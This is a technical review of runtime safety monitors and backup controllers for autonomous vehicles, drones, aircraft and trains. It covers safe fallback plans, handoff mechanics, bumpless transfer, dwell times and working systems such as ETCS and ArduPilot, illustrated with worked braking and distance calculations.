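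A recovery can fail even if every part of the system works as designed. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates three linked systems that must together keep an average temperature above a limit. When all three were compromised at once, two had recovery times of 0.0116 seconds, and the third had a recovery time of 0.140 seconds, about 12 times as long. The third did not recover, and the temperature fell below the limit.

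*RISK* (2026), which audits industrial control systems, calls a state "too late to recover" if, when the alarm comes, the recovery procedure can no longer restore the system's intended operating state safely and in time. An emergency shutdown doesn't count as a recovery. The requirement may be less demanding for a fallback monitor, because its backup controller often only has to stop the machine safely. For example, a car that can no longer return to its lane in time may still be able to brake before it hits anything.

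## What can the backup controller safely do without new measurements?

Without new measurements, the backup controller can safely carry out a manoeuvre that works wherever the machine and the objects around it could have moved since the last measurement. Some states have no such manoeuvre, and it may be too late to look for one after a sensor has failed. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in states where one exists, even while every sensor is working.

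Braking for a stationary obstacle is the simplest case, because a car with its brakes fully on needs no more readings to stop. A moving obstacle is harder. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s, and its camera fails. With a handoff latency of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 11.3 metres before it stops, which takes just under 2 seconds. The pedestrian could come 5.9 metres closer in that time, so the handoff has to start at least 17.2 metres away. With a working camera, the car could often drive on, because it would detect that the pedestrian was staying on the pavement.

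### Avoiding everywhere an unseen object could go

Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, calculate all the states from which a vehicle can avoid an object it may lose sight of at any moment. They call this set the Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel. They assume the vehicle always has data on its own position and speed, and that engineers know how fast the object can move and turn.

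The calculation treats the problem as a game in which the vehicle first commits to a whole series of commands, based only on where it last detected the object. The object then moves in the most dangerous way it can, with a full view of the vehicle. A function d measures how far the two are from a collision and is negative if they collide. The starting state is in the kernel if some series of commands keeps d at or above zero throughout, whatever the object does.

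Searching through every combination of movements would be very hard. But the vehicle and the object move independently, so the calculation can be split into two steps:

1. Find everywhere the object could be at each moment after the last sighting.
2. Work backwards to find the vehicle states from which at least one path avoids that whole region at every moment.

Each step requires solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a differential equation that describes how the edge of a set moves over time. Engineers solve it in advance on a grid of states, so the vehicle can look up the answer in milliseconds. The grid is practical only for fairly simple models, and its spacing causes small errors that a safety argument has to account for.

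Laine and colleagues worked through an example with two cars, without giving units of length. The controlled car can drive at up to 4 units per second and turn at up to 1 radian per second. The other car, which it may lose sight of, has limits of 3 and 0.75. They calculated the kernel for a horizon of 5 seconds. It excluded only the states in which the cars had already collided, or the controlled car was heading towards the other and could not turn away in time. From every other state, the controlled car could escape because it was faster.

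In one case the cars faced opposite directions, and the first car started inside the region the other could reach within 5 seconds. This state was still in the kernel because the first car could get out before the other arrived. A simpler rule that kept the car out of the whole 5-second region would have been needlessly strict.

The method can also allow for objects the vehicle has never seen by starting its first step from every position beyond sensor range.

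### How long the guarantee lasts

A kernel calculated for 5 seconds guarantees safety for only 5 seconds after the last sighting, unless a longer calculation would give the same set. In the two-car example, the set had almost stopped changing by 5 seconds, so the guarantee effectively had no time limit.

If the unseen car were the faster one, driving away would keep the first car safe only for a limited time. With the two speed limits swapped, the first car could drive directly away at 3 units per second, but the region the other might occupy would spread at 4. A gap of 10 units would therefore guarantee at most 10 seconds of safety. Before then, the first car would have to regain sight of the other car or reach somewhere the other car could not follow.

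Laine and colleagues also assume that the vehicle detects the loss of sight immediately. With the 400-millisecond detection delay used earlier, the unseen car could move 1.2 units before the alarm and the first car could drive 1.6 units towards it, so in a head-on approach the edge of the kernel would have to move back by up to 2.8 units. The example uses calculated sets and no driving tests, so it doesn't show how often a car would have to slow down or change course to stay in the kernel.

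### Stored plans that have already passed a check

A vehicle doesn't need a map of every safe state if it always has one safe plan. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this idea to remove a requirement of ordinary Simplex, which is that engineers must verify the backup controller in advance. On each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
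2. An unverified planner extends it into a sequence of commands that should end safely.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the state or the disturbances are uncertain, it computes the reachable set instead.
4. If the sequence is safe, including when its last command repeats forever, it replaces the stored sequence. If the check fails or takes too long, the monitor keeps the old one.
5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence and deletes it from the list.

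The safety proof again uses induction. If the stored sequence is safe from the current state, what remains of it is safe from the next state. The monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence, so the machine stays safe even if the learned controller and the planner are both wrong. The proof requires a correct monitor, an accurate model and a safe initial sequence.

This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the learned controller always stays in control. Each of its commands must leave a safe sequence available, the planner must always find one, and the monitor must always accept it.

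Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations where robots swapped places across a circle. In a run with seven robots, the planner produced crossing paths at step 11, and the stored sequence from the previous step kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots still reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7.

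The researchers also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other. The planner used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, and these networks can make mistakes in larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

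The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a 30-second plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds. The system chose new commands every 2 seconds. A late check is safe because the stored plan continues, but that plan would often take over from the learned controller unless the computer were faster or simulated the aircraft in parallel.

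These tests covered bad plans, not failed sensors. A stored sequence is a fixed list, so it can run without new measurements but can't correct errors. In one calculation for the seven robots, each robot's initial position and velocity could both be wrong by 0.1 units. After 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, each robot could be 0.46 units from its predicted position, so two robots could be 0.92 units closer together than planned. After the list ends, the robots coast at constant speed, so the error keeps growing.

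The F-16 plans depend on sensors even more, because they are lists of turns, and the aircraft's low-level controllers need measurements to carry out each turn while holding speed and altitude. If those measurements failed too, the plans would no longer be safe.

### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

Self-driving researchers usually call a stored plan of this kind a fail-safe trajectory. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) cites one paper on checking a car's plans while it drives, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that plans a movement must produce both an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier then checks that the fail-safe trajectory does not overlap any area where other road users could be.

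This check uses the same worst-case regions as the first step of the Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel, but only has to find one safe path from the car's current state. The intended trajectory can rely on what other drivers will probably do, as long as the car can still switch to the fail-safe trajectory if they do something else.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the idea to roads where buildings or parked vehicles hide other traffic. The planner already has a verified fail-safe trajectory and looks for a new movement that will leave another fail-safe trajectory available at the next step. If its first choice fails this check, it tries more cautious ones, and if none passes, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step.

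A fail-safe trajectory that brakes gently is more comfortable but restricts normal driving more. Braking at 4 m/s², the compromise used in that paper's evaluation, a car takes 5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, twice as long as at 8 m/s². A hidden car travelling at 15 m/s could cover 75 metres in that time instead of 37.5, so the planner has to keep twice as much road clear of possible conflicts.

### Keeping a fallback that does not use the failed sensor

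A fallback plan can also rely on the sensors that still work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller built on this idea. The design assumes that a neural network's position estimate can become wrong by any amount, while a few simpler measurements stay accurate.

A recovery set is a set of safe states in which a controller can keep the machine forever using only simpler measurements. For a drone, one such set contains every state in which it is on the ground and not moving. There, the drone can switch off its motors and no longer needs to detect obstacles.

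The method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. The controller makes two plans at once. The normal plan uses the neural network's estimate to pursue the task, and the fallback plan uses only the simpler measurements to reach a recovery set. Both plans must start with the same command, and the fallback plan must work for every disturbance and estimation error within set limits.

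If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine continues with the fallback plan from the previous step, because the newest estimate may be wrong. The normal and fallback plans shared their first command, so the machine is already following the fallback plan. Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine never breaks its safety limits if a fallback plan exists at the start and the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first excessive estimation error.

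In two simulated tests, a drone lost its camera-based position estimate but could still measure its orientation and velocity. In the first, the camera failed while the drone was landing. A controller with no fallback plan crashed the drone, while the new controller flew it back up into open space.

In the second simulation, the drone had to cross a busy road. It could land safely on either side but not on the road. As it approached, it slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side. It crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A comparison controller, which looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, came down on the road.

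The simulations used a perfect monitor, which real systems don't have. Sinha and colleagues therefore also set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using recorded perception failures. Guaranteeing at most a 5% risk that the alarm comes too late requires at least 20 recorded failures, and guaranteeing a risk of at most one in 10,000 requires at least 10,000. As with Shojaei's recovery deadline, the guarantee weakens if conditions change.

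### Allowing for errors during the backup manoeuvre

Fallback-safe MPC assumes that its remaining measurements are exact. If they are noisy, the backup controller acts on an inaccurate state estimate. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this error in a safety filter that uses a backup controller.

At each moment, the filter predicts, without any new measurements, the path the machine would take under the backup controller for the next T seconds. It surrounds this path with a tube that contains every state the machine could be in. The whole tube must stay in the safe set. By the end, it must also be inside a smaller backup set, where the backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely. The filter allows only commands that keep such a path available.

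The current error bound sets the width of the tube and grows exponentially along the path. A tighter bound is available for linear machines. In the first simulation, the controller has to keep a mass within 2 units of the centre of a line. After 2 seconds, an initial error of 0.2 grows to 0.48 under the tighter bound but to 1.48 under the general one, which would leave the mass very little room to move.

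In the first simulation, the mass stayed within its limits. In the second, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate below 0.1 radians per second, using gyroscopes that could be wrong by up to 0.01 radians per second. The new filter kept the spacecraft within the limit, but an ordinary backup filter, which treated the estimate as exact, let the spacecraft exceed it.

Both simulations provided measurements throughout, so they tested the method against noise but not a complete loss of data. The proof covers T seconds without measurements (2 and 3 seconds in these examples), but it assumes the sensors work again once the machine reaches the backup set. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that for a machine navigating by camera, the backup set could be a place with plenty of visual features. The proof also assumes an exact model and no outside disturbances.

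### The cost in speed and freedom of movement

All these methods restrict the machine before anything has failed, in exchange for a safe option if something does.

| Method | What must still work after the loss | What it costs in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel | Measurements of the vehicle's own state | More distance from anything that might move into its path |
| Black-Box Simplex | Low-level control, with small enough errors | No command without a checked safe ending |
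| Fail-safe trajectories | Steering, braking and the car's own position | Lower speed where the view is short |
| Fallback-safe MPC | A few simple, accurate sensors | Slowing down or waiting until a refuge is within reach |
| Output-feedback backup barriers | Sensors in the backup set | A margin that grows with the length of the manoeuvre |

For a car, much of the drawback of planning for gentler braking is that it must drive more slowly. Suppose the car can see 50 metres of clear road and must be able to stop within that distance, with a handoff latency of 0.3 seconds. It can drive at up to 22.8 m/s (82 km/h) if its fail-safe trajectory brakes at 6 m/s², but only 18.8 m/s (68 km/h) if it brakes at 4 m/s².

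A controller that checks an actual plan can interfere less than one that follows a cautious general rule. In a simulation with four F-16s, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which took them far off course. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart and changed course much less, while still meeting the 1,500-foot minimum.

An even less demanding approach is to restrict nothing and respond only after a fault. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that designers mostly handle internal faults, such as sensor failures, this way. Designers increasingly handle uncertainty about other road users with plans that keep several options open. For example, if another car may cut in on a motorway, a reactive planner makes a cautious stop only after the car cuts in. A planner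 prepared for both possibilities can choose a path that suits either until the other driver's intention is clear.

Responding after the fault is enough if a safe response is always available, as it is for a slow robot in an empty warehouse. The drone that came down on the road had no safe response left by the time its camera failed.

### When stopping is safe

The backup controller can rely on stopping only if the machine can then stay stopped safely without new measurements. A car on an empty road meets this condition because, once it has stopped and applied the parking brake, its position error no longer grows and nothing is coming towards it.

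A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of such aircraft could instead fly in circles that don't intersect, to give people time to intervene. At the simulated F-16s' speed of 246 m/s, a turn of 3 degrees per second produces a circle about 9.4 kilometres across. An aircraft that holds this turn without measuring its position also drifts with the wind. A wind of 10 m/s would carry it 6 kilometres in ten minutes, so the circles may not stay apart. The crew or ground controllers also have to find somewhere for the aircraft to land before its fuel runs out.

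An automated car that stops in fast traffic risks being hit from behind. Suppose it stops in its lane just beyond a bend on a motorway. A driver following at 30 m/s first sees it from 100 metres away, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². That driver needs 109 metres to stop, so hits the car at about 11 m/s (41 km/h). At 10 m/s, the same driver would need only 22 metres. The automated car can stop equally easily in both cases, but on the motorway it ends up in an unsafe state.

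Whether stopping counts as safe also depends on what engineers assume about other drivers. In Laine and colleagues' two-car example, stopping would not count as safe, because the unseen car could drive into the stationary one. A designer who assumes that other drivers will always avoid a stationary car would count the same stop as safe. That assumption is more reasonable on a quiet street than on a motorway at night.

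In fast traffic, a better fallback may be to pull onto the hard shoulder before stopping, but this needs more information than braking does. A heading error of half a degree makes the car drift 1.3 metres sideways in 6 seconds at 25 m/s, which is enough to take a typical car out of its lane. If the car has to cross another lane, its stored plan must also allow for everywhere the vehicles in that lane could be. The plan is much simpler from the lane next to the shoulder, so one way to preserve this option is to keep the learned controller in that lane whenever traffic would make a stop elsewhere dangerous.

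## How is control transferred, and when is it given back?

To transfer control, the monitor blocks the learned controller's commands and connects a backup controller whose internal state suits what the machine is doing at that moment. It can return control much more slowly, because waiting usually reduces performance rather than safety. The machine should first be far enough from danger that the backup controller won't have to take over again immediately. After a measurement gap, there should also be evidence that the monitor's estimate is accurate again.

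### The four steps of a handoff

Once the monitor has decided to take over, the handoff has four steps:

1. **Block the learned controller's command.** The switch either discards the command or freezes it, repeating the last value until the backup controller has a command ready. The frozen command may be the one that caused the danger, so the switch should hold it for one cycle at most.
2. **Set the backup controller's internal state.** Any values that it carries from one cycle to the next must suit the machine's current motion.
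3. **Send the first command.** If this command carries a new epoch number, the actuator can reject an older command from the learned controller that arrives late.
4. **Check that the actuator obeys.** The monitor compares the command with what the machine physically does.

An acknowledgement message isn't enough to confirm that the last step has happened. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, found that their open-source mobile network software acknowledged commands to divide up radio capacity without carrying them out. In a car, the monitor can measure brake pressure or deceleration instead. In the earlier table of delays, brake pressure took up to 180 milliseconds to build, so the monitor must wait at least that long before concluding that the brakes have failed. It needs another way to stop the car if they have, and the trigger set must allow for the roughly 4 metres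 that a car at 20 m/s travels during the wait.

### Bumpless transfer

The second step matters most for backup controllers with memory. A common example is the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which adds a term proportional to the present error and an integral term proportional to the sum of all past errors. As Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems*, the integral term automatically settles at the steady command that a task needs. In their model of a car, holding 20 m/s takes about 17% of full throttle on a level road and, by the same equation, 47% on a 4% slope.

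Suppose the learned controller is driving up that slope at 20.5 m/s. The backup controller, whose target is 20 m/s, calculates commands in the background, but they have no effect, so its error stays at −0.5 m/s. If its integral term changes by 0.1 per second for each m/s of error, the term falls by 3 in a minute, which is three times the whole range of the throttle. When the backup controller takes over, it shuts the throttle completely, although the car is only slightly too fast. Even at 5 m/s below the target speed, the integral term would take six seconds to recover.

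Engineers call a handoff without such a jump a bumpless transfer. The PID controller (a PI controller with a third term) in Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* works backwards to find the integral term that makes its output equal to the command already in force. If the proportional term is 0.2 times the error, it contributes −0.1 here, so the integral term must be 0.57 to give a throttle setting of 0.47. After the switch, the throttle closes gradually, starting at 0.05 per second.

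*Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) also avoids the jump, by having both controllers calculate only changes to the command, which one shared integrator adds up. In its experiment, transfers were smooth both at a steady output and while the output was still changing. For controllers with more complicated memories, *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) chooses the new controller's starting state so that its recent inputs and outputs would have matched the real ones as closely as possible.

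A smooth ("bumpless") transfer can be the wrong choice in an emergency. Suppose the learned controller is accelerating a car at 2 m/s² towards an obstacle and the backup controller needs to brake at 6 m/s². If the backup controller changes the command at a steady rate over one second, a car travelling at 20 m/s takes 46.7 metres to stop, compared with 33.3 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s² immediately. Bumpless transfer suits a backup controller that has to keep the machine running, such as one that steers a car onto the hard shoulder. For an emergency stop, the monitor should discard the old command.

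### A backup that is already running

A backup controller can run all the time or start only when the monitor needs it, and *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) describes both options. A controller that runs while disabled replaces its own output with the live command on each cycle, so its internal values settle before it takes over. MathWorks offers a similar "tracking mode" in its PID software. A controller that starts only when needed instead calculates its starting values directly from the current measurement and command.

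Direct calculation is fast, but one measurement may not be enough. Suppose the backup controller has to calculate the car's speed from a radar that measures the distance to a stationary obstacle to within 0.5 metres. Two readings taken 50 milliseconds apart could give a speed wrong by 20 m/s. If the readings are a second apart, the error is at most 1 m/s, but a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres in that time, and the trigger set would have to be smaller by that distance. If the backup controller is already running, it has this estimate when the handoff begins.

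Some systems can delay a transfer of control. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) adds a new controller to a fluid flow and waits for the disturbance from starting it to die away before switching to a simpler version of that controller.

Running the backup controller continuously uses computing power. Its state estimate also includes any false readings that arrive before the alarm, so the controller needs an older checkpoint to return to.

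### When both controllers use one stale estimate

A handoff replaces the program that calculates the commands, but if both programs use the same stale estimate, the error remains. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and its radar has frozen at a reading of 60 metres that is 0.6 seconds old when the brakes take effect. The backup controller plans a gentle stop in 60 metres, which needs braking of 3.3 m/s². The obstacle is only 48 metres away, so the car hits it at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). Full braking would have stopped the car in 33 metres.

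Bumpless transfer can hide this problem. The backward calculation makes the first command match the previous one even if the measured error is wrong. If the estimated speed is 20.5 m/s but the true speed is 19 m/s, the throttle setting jumps by 0.3 when measurements resume.

Because the state estimate may be out of date at handover, the backup controller needs its own source of data, a plan that works for every state within the estimate's error bound, or a manoeuvre such as full braking that doesn't depend on the estimate.

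### Chattering and separate thresholds

Suppose a car is following another at the same speed. The monitor takes over when the measured gap is below 30 metres and returns control when the gap is above 30. If the true gap is exactly 30 metres, noise puts about half the readings on each side. With 20 independent readings per second, control switches about ten times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out actuators and disturbs the machine again before it has recovered from the previous switch.

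Separate thresholds for taking and returning control prevent most of the switching caused by noise. Suppose the monitor takes over at 30 metres and returns control only at 33, and the noise in the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A false return at a true gap of 30 metres then requires an error of at least six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion readings if the noise is Gaussian.

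Using separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back slows the switching between controllers but doesn't prevent it. If the thresholds are 3 m apart, and the backup controller widens the gap at 3 m/s before the learned controller closes it at the same speed, control still switches every second. Requiring each controller to stay in charge for a minimum period, called a dwell time, limits how often control can switch.

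### How long should the dwell time be?

Frequent switching can be dangerous even if each controller works well alone. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, note that rapid switching can make a machine's state grow without limit although every controller would stabilise it individually. The standard remedy comes from Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. They give each controller a function V that is zero when the machine is at its target and grows as it moves away. Two constants describe the switching:

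- **λ** is the slowest rate at which V decays while its controller is in charge.
- **μ** is the largest factor by which V can increase when the machine switches to another controller, because the new controller has a different V.

If switches are τ seconds apart, V shrinks by a factor of at least exp(−λτ) between them and grows by a factor of at most μ at each one. V falls overall if μ·exp(−λτ) < 1, which gives:

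τ > ln(μ)/λ

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, τ must be more than 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. With switches 3 seconds apart, V falls by at least 11% from one switch to the next. With switches 2 seconds apart, it could grow by 47% each time, or almost 50-fold over ten switches.

Hespanha and Morse prove that a long enough dwell time always exists for a set of stable linear systems, and for nonlinear ones with suitable V functions. (They write the decay rate of V as 2λ₀, so in their notation the formula is ln(μ)/(2λ₀).) Only the average time between switches has to be long enough. Their definition permits at most N₀ + t/τ switches in t seconds, where N₀ allows for short bursts. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 3 seconds, the system can switch up to 22 times in a minute, and a few of those switches can come close together.

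Separate thresholds can also guarantee an average dwell time. One such system gives each controller a score based on recent errors and switches only if another controller's score is lower by a set factor. With two controllers, a factor of 2, and old errors losing weight at a rate of 0.1 per second, the average dwell time is ln(2)/(0.1 × 2), or about 3.5 seconds.

The stability theorem doesn't prove that a fallback monitor is safe, because it requires every controller to be stable and nobody has verified that the learned one is. The dwell time, which is the minimum time a controller must stay in charge, should apply only to the backup controller so that it never delays a takeover. If the learned controller had to stay in charge for 2.8 seconds, a car at 20 m/s would travel 56 metres before the monitor could act.

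In their delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues set the wait before control is returned to the learned controller at 12.45 seconds. This was the longest time the backup controller needed to return to the path in about 1.2 million simulations from the states they allowed. On a square track, the average speed fell from 0.73 m/s with the learned controller alone to 0.49 m/s with the fallback monitor, partly because of this wait. With a deliberately undertrained controller, the robot strayed 0.94 metres from the path. This was within the 1-metre limit but beyond the 0.68 metres predicted by the simulations, which had not covered such sharp turns. For the same reason, 12.45 seconds may not be the true worst case.

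### Allowing for delay in the dwell time

If the controllers work from old data, the dwell time has to account for the delay. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, show that linear systems remain stable if the delays stay below certain limits and the average dwell time is long enough.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran a mobile network with a simulated radio link, in which one program reserved capacity for urgent traffic and another cut total capacity to save energy. If a program can't yet measure the effect of its last change, it may make the same change again and overshoot. The researchers estimated the delay around this control loop at about 7 seconds. They added an arbiter that blocked further changes to a setting for 8 seconds, so that each change would be based on measurements that included the effect of the previous one.

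With the arbiter, the remaining variation in total capacity fell from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, out of 51. But the dwell time caused only 11 of the arbiter's 548 rejections, and the other 537 came from a check that the reserved capacity fitted within the total, so the experiment provides little evidence about the dwell time. The urgent traffic also missed its delay target slightly more often with the arbiter. Both programs followed simple rules, and the researchers only sketch their proof that the changes eventually stop.

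The same reasoning sets a minimum dwell time for the car's backup controller. In the earlier table, the brakes take up to 0.2 seconds to respond to the monitor's decision, and a reading of the result takes up to another 0.1 seconds to reach the monitor. A dwell time of less than 0.3 seconds could therefore end before the monitor has any evidence that braking has worked.

### Neural Simplex

In early Simplex designs, the backup controller kept control until somebody re-enabled the other one by hand. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, propose two conditions for returning control automatically:

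- The monitor simulates the learned controller driving the machine for the next T steps and returns control if no takeover would be necessary in that time.
- The monitor returns control when the machine is at least a set distance from any state that would trigger a takeover. (The formula in the paper uses the largest such distance, but the rule needs the smallest.)

Their simulated rover uses the second condition. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup controller takes over if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It gives control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for the next four steps. The researchers found that the exact settings made little difference.

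While the backup controller drives, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. The system simulates each one for one step and retrains the learned controller with a large penalty for any that would have triggered a takeover. After about 71,000 updates, the researchers tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points. The number of runs that would have needed a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less. Progress was uneven, and after 20,000 updates more runs timed out than before.

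In a simulated artificial pancreas, 61 updates reduced the number of runs that needed a takeover from all 1,000 to none. The researchers had deliberately undertrained that controller, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

Retraining the learned controller does not affect the safety proof, but engineers would have to measure again any statistics taken from the old version, such as Shojaei's recovery deadline.

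### Blending the two commands

A system can mix the two controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly between them. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, give each command a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the weights. They report that a small car using this method left its indoor track 60% less often, and drove faster, than with its neural network alone.

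The researchers recommend blending the two controllers' commands only for machines that can tolerate some violations of their limits. A blend of a safe command and an unsafe one may be unsafe. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² with a weight of 0.3 and the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s² with a weight of 0.7, the car brakes at only 3.6 m/s². It then needs 56 metres to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 33 metres under the backup controller alone. Two safe commands can also combine into an unsafe one. If one controller steers left round a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the car into the tree.

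### Returning control after a measurement gap

Phan and colleagues point out that their choice of return condition doesn't affect safety, because the monitor can always take over again. This is true only if the monitor has the machine's true state, as they assume. After a measurement gap, the check that would trigger the next takeover relies on the same state estimate, which may be out of date. The monitor therefore needs to meet three conditions before it returns control.

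Giving control back requires several consistent new measurements, because the first reading after a long gap barely tests the state estimate. If the predicted distance has a standard deviation of 8 metres, the usual limit of three standard deviations accepts any reading within 24 metres of the prediction. Once the estimator has used that reading, the limit for the next one can be about 2 metres. The number of readings to require is a matter of engineering practice, because it depends on how the sensor tends to fail.

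Under the Simplex safety proof, the error bound must be small enough that every state within it is in the trigger set. At an estimated 20 m/s, the car must be at least 41.5 metres from the obstacle if its speed and distance are known exactly, and at least 45.8 metres if the speed is known to within 1 m/s and the distance to within 0.5 metres.

**The machine should be well inside the recoverable set.** The size of this extra margin is again a practical choice, but a designer can calculate what a given margin guarantees. The same car would have to be 109 metres from the obstacle to rule out another takeover for 2 seconds, whatever the learned controller does. If the monitor could establish with certainty that the car had stopped, about 8 metres would be enough.

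Another gap in the data may also follow. At 20 m/s, the staleness limit was 0.64 seconds at 60 metres and 1.93 seconds at 100 metres, so if gaps of a second are common, the next one will force another handoff at 60 metres but not at 100. A learned controller that remembers recent readings should also run in the background until new data have replaced those from the gap.

Stopping makes the margin easier to meet, but the monitor can't easily detect a frozen radar while the car is stationary. If another sensor shows that the way is clear, the backup controller can creep forward at walking pace while the monitor checks that the measured distance falls as the wheels turn.

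## What time limits and handoff rules do working systems use?

Working systems start a handoff when a time limit expires or an estimated error becomes too large. Published time limits range from a few seconds in cars to 40 seconds on German railways, and few of the documents explain the choice. In most of these systems, the normal controller is a person or conventional software rather than a learned controller, so a rule that is safe for them may not be safe for a neural network.

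### Trains that lose radio contact

The European Train Control System (ETCS) stops trains from running past the point they have permission to reach. On Level 2 lines, a control centre called the radio block centre sends this permission by radio. The train's computer applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time.

ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry in the EU railway agency's data definitions, describes this setting as the maximum time a train may run without a safe message from the centre before it reacts. Each country chooses its own value and reaction. In Germany the limit is 40 seconds, according to the network operator DB Netz's table of national values, *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022). When the time runs out, the train's computer applies the service brake, the one used for ordinary stops.

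The 40 seconds start when the radio block centre creates the message, so a message that spends 5 seconds in the network has 35 left when it arrives. This is close to measuring age from the sensor reading, but it leaves out any time the information spent at the centre before the message was created.

At 300 km/h, a train covers 3.3 kilometres in 40 seconds. It can run that far without a new message because its computer has stored a limit and will brake for it. The danger is that the centre may need to withdraw the permission, perhaps because something has blocked the line, when it can't reach the train. The 40-second limit is the same at every speed, although a train at 100 km/h covers only 1.1 kilometres in that time. DB Netz gives no reason for choosing 40 seconds.

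The same table does adjust the braking calculation for speed. For trains that use ETCS's general braking formula, the computer uses 88% of the nominal braking strength below 155 km/h, but only 58% from 300 km/h upwards. It also adds 15% to the brakes' nominal build-up time. These margins apply to the backup manoeuvre and to part of the handoff latency.

DB Netz also lets the emergency brake on Level 2 lines release as soon as its cause has gone, but on lines with the simpler Level 1 Limited Supervision, the train must come to a standstill first.

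### The F-16's ground-collision system

The F-16's normal controller is the pilot, and its fallback is Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that has no countdown of this kind. When Auto GCAS predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016 in which a student pilot had passed out and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. At that average rate, the aircraft would have lost more than 270 metres of height for each second of delay.

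The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, avoid getting in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. This order explains why it must not start a recovery when its navigation has failed. A designer would need a different order if an unverified neural network replaced the pilot.

Passenger aircraft use a related check on navigation data. Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring compares signals from more GPS satellites than the receiver needs to calculate its position. If the signals are inconsistent, the receiver can warn the crew and may be able to identify the faulty signal.

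### Drones that lose their position

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots for drones and other small vehicles. Both estimate position with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems.

ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a threshold on estimated error above which a ground rover switches to HOLD and stops. Values between 0.8 and 1.0 make the failsafe less likely to trigger, a value as low as 0.6 makes it trigger sooner, and 0 turns it off. The documentation explains that a high threshold lets the rover travel further off course before it stops, while a low one may stop it unnecessarily in hard turns or on rough ground.

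ArduPilot's page of the same name for multicopters describes a time limit with a different purpose. The filter compares each GPS reading with the position predicted from the inertial sensors and normally rejects a reading that is too far away. If the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about 7 seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to match the GPS readings it had been rejecting.

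The reset is sensible if the inertial estimate has drifted. For example, a tilt error of one degree produces a position error of about 4 metres in 7 seconds. But if interference has moved the GPS position by 100 metres, the reset makes the estimate much worse.

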